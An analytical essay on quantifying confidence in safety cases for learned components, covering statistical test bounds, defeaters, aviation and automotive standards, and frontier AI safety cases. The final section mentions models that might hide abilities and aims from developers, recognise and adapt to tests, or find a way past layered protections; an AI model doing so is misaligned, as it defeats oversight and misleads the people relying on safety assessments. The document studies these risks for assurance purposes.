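The limit of four missed signs is a compromise. If the true miss probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the staff expect one miss in 5,000 approaches and will find four or more in only about 2% of years. If the probability rises to 10⁻³, they will find four or more in about 73% of years, so a fivefold increase could go unnoticed for a year or two.

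The aircraft can keep flying after the claim is withdrawn, because the pilots can switch off the alert and watch for signs themselves, as they are already supposed to do. If a component has no such fallback, the safety case should state what the operator will do when the claim lapses.

A small doubt about the conditions can invalidate even this modest claim. Suppose the bound is the failure probability when the conditions hold, but there is a 1% chance that one is false and that the component then misses a tenth of signs. The total failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0012, six times the allowance. To get back to 0.0002, the engineers could double the failure-free approaches to 30,000 and reduce the doubt to 0.1%. The extra testing is routine, but reducing the doubt tenfold requires finding out which conditions could be false.

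Some products can't satisfy the line about the frozen version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications use a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. An application's owner could then have a failure-free record for a model that no longer answers the requests. Before a claim of this kind makes sense, the owner needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the version fixed, or at least to announce changes.

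### Recording what could defeat the claim

Safety engineers usually lay out such a claim as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such diagrams for autonomous systems, in a report for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. All of them include a search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not be supported.

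A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording of the sign detector missing 20 signs in one week. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. If it turns out that the labellers never saw the airport maps, the 15,000 clean approaches no longer show that the detector is excellent, although it may still be.

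Bloomfield and colleagues propose a pattern for handling undercutting defeaters. An engineer starts with a claim and the confidence that statistics alone would give it, such as 95%. She lists the ways the assumptions could be wrong and assesses how much doubt they add. She then restates the claim with the confidence that remains, and adds a separate claim justifying how she combined the statistical confidence with the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that methods for combining them are still a research topic. Engineers often deal with each defeater until they judge it insignificant, and leave the confidence unchanged.

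Leaving out a doubt about an assumption because it seems insignificant is reasonable when the claimed failure probability is one in a hundred, but not when it is one in a million. If a false assumption would raise the failure probability to 10⁻³, a 0.1% doubt about it adds 10⁻⁶, which is as large as the whole claimed figure. Few people can tell a 0.1% doubt from a 0.01% doubt by intuition, so the engineer has to estimate the doubt at least roughly before she can leave it out.

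*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a more systematic way to search. Engineers keep the safety argument separate from a confidence argument, and connect the two wherever the safety argument relies on context, such as the list of airports, relies on evidence, such as the labels, or draws an inference, such as counting each approach as an independent test. This separation makes it harder to hide an assumption in a footnote. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate one confidence score for the whole argument, but the paper points out that these scores depend on subjective values for the individual parts.

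### What the standards ask for

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives engineers little help with learned components. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but this doesn't settle whether a network may detect obstacles. It gives more guidance on statistical evidence, including a table in its annex on software already in use, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. At 95% confidence, the table lists 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4, which is the 3/n rule applied to the strict end of each SIL range.

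The annex is informative, not mandatory, and engineers should not copy its numbers without checking them. In the reproduced table, SIL 1 in continuous operation requires 4.6 × 10⁵ hours at 99% confidence but 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95%. Higher confidence can't require less evidence, so the first figure is presumably a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶. For a network that can process 300,000 images in minutes, meeting the annex's conditions is harder than running enough tests. Bishop and colleagues add that IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system belongs in its SIL. ISO and IEC have worked on a specification for AI in functional safety, TS 22440.

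Carmakers have to combine several standards. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They find that ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, calls for engineers to remove every error they identify, which is impossible for a camera system that will always miss a few pedestrians. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from such limitations, suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle among its components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts both standards to AI, covers how to use a target error rate for the learned component but assumes that somebody has already derived that rate from the vehicle's risk limit.

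BMW filled the gap with its own calculations. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Uniform priors then give failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same encounter is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the system only as a whole, without using results for each sensor, would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same figure.

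The saving depends on independence. Werling and colleagues assume it because the sensors are of different types (a camera, a lidar and a radar), but only for a first analysis. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the two weaker sensors fail in the same scenes, in which case the system fails with probability 0.002. The total failure probability then rises to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the original figure. This increase is tolerable, and much smaller than in the one-in-a-million example, because the target is less ambitious and the failure probability without independence is still low. The framework also includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

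Aviation authorities are divided on failure rates for software, including learned models. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a failure rate cannot be inferred from the level of rigour used in development. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai's August 2023 post to a mailing list of safety engineers, described ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), a standard for AI in aircraft that American and European committees were drafting. The standard's first issue was to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Committee members disagreed about whether such a model has a failure rate, just as engineers had disagreed about ordinary software. In a concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted its view that software has none.

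### The dispute over using numbers

Bishop and colleagues, who include Littlewood and Bloomfield, want safety cases to state probabilities and the doubt about them. Their best argument is that the decision requires a number whether or not anyone writes it down. A power station's owner has to combine the software with pumps, valves and operators, and can't use a phrase such as "high confidence" in that calculation. Unstated doubt also tends to get lost as an assessment is passed up, as happened at Sizewell B. A British study group chaired by Littlewood or one of his co-authors discussed a rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it when the paper appeared.

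*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI risks, using the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The paper argues that such choices have to rely on rough expert probabilities because nothing else is available. This is convincing when a rough figure is enough to decide, as when an estimate of between 1% and 10% is reason to delay a launch. It doesn't follow that experts can certify a failure probability of one in a million, and Bishop and colleagues themselves note that experts are very poor at judging extreme probabilities.

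Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software. They argue that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, and that real programs violate this assumption. For example, a program with a counter that overflows on run 65,536 succeeds 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 works for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020.

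These examples are less damaging than they look, because both bounds are correct for long-run frequencies. The leap-year program fails once every four years, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is below the upper bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ that the 3/t rule gives after 35,040 failure-free hours. The counter fails once in 65,536 runs, which is also within its bound. But in these sequences the long-run frequency can't be used as the probability that the next run fails, which is why von Mises excluded them. The examples are still a serious warning for fleets, because every copy of the leap-year program would fail on the same day.

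Their objection is weaker for learned components in one respect and stronger in another. They allow that a constant failure probability may be justified for simple software that remembers nothing between runs, which also describes a frozen network that classifies single images. But they stress how hard it is to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on, and this is much harder for a network that finds patterns in millions of pixels.

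Daniels and Tudor rely on development standards and mathematical proof instead of failure rates. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but it is itself a statistical argument from service history, with the whole industry as the sample. It also doesn't transfer to learned components. In the accidents they describe, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software correctly followed unsafe requirements. The development process is reliable at implementing stated requirements, but a sign detector has few of these because its training data serve as most of the requirement.

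Proof has the same difficulty, since nobody can write down a formula for what a No Entry sign looks like in the rain. The paper's experiment used conventional car software in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. Reviewers using a proof tool from Tudor's company found all 48 and one more. People using two other methods also found the 48 but missed the extra one, and the tool's main advantage was that it took 60 to 80% less time. This is evidence that proof is becoming more practical, but it doesn't show that proof can replace a failure rate.

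Khlaaf objects that counting failures as if they were random doesn't reveal the design problems that cause them. She prefers to examine hazards of the whole system within a stated operational design domain. The objection is fair, because developers can't tell from a figure of 10⁻⁴ what to repair. But her method still grades how likely a hazard is. She places her example, a language model that produces biased text, in a category that runs from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. Someone has to justify that range too, though a range spanning a factor of a hundred is much easier to defend than a bound of one in a million.

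Braband and Schäbe accept tests for low SILs but ask for an analytical model of the data where testing would take too long. Such a model adds an assumption that may be false. If an engineer calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ from a normal distribution, but there is a 1% chance that the tail is heavier and the probability is actually 10⁻³, the overall failure probability is about 10⁻⁵.

### Frontier models

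Developers of the most capable AI models began to discuss safety cases around 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers argue separately that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, then examine how the subsystems interact. Assigning a probability to every claim and combining the probabilities is optional. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in the same year. It wrote that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible.

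*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also treats a safety case as a claim about the probability of unacceptable outcomes. It covers models that might hide their abilities and aims from their developers, and it says that many of the assumptions its arguments need have not been confidently satisfied. The chance of a false assumption in the formula could therefore be far above 1%. If it is 30%, and a false assumption would raise the probability of catastrophe to 1%, the total probability is at least 0.3%, however reassuring the test results are.

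Some developers avoid absolute figures by arguing, as Lee and colleagues describe, that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which often never had a safety certificate. A comparison can cancel some errors, because both sides may face the same inputs and graders. But the result still depends on the baseline's unknown failure probability, and it doesn't cover failures that only the new system can produce.

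The condition that tests represent real use can easily fail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and concluded that tests should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length. Length matters because a model has more opportunities to go wrong in a long task. If a model takes an unwanted action with probability 10⁻⁵ at each step, independently, it does so at least once in about 0.05% of tasks with 50 steps and about 5% of tasks with 5,000.

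OpenAI then built new tests from the observed failures and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is a good way to find and repair faults, but a test set made of past failures, like any test set full of edge cases, doesn't give the failure rate in service.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists the main rules:

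- The documentation covers how the developers train the model to behave well, how they isolate it and how they monitor it. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them.
- Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
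- If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

Bu's account mentions no failure probability, but several of the rules serve the same purpose as the conditions in a numerical claim. The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, and pausing as planned would amount to withdrawing the claim. Many older safety cases have nothing this definite. But the rule about new findings helps only if someone makes those findings in time.

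According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and organised its protections in four layers, so that others could help if one failed. At each stage of development, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Turning that judgement into a figure would require knowing how likely the layers are to fail together. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. If there were also a 1% chance that a capable model had found a way past all four at once, the figure would be about 1%, a hundred times higher.
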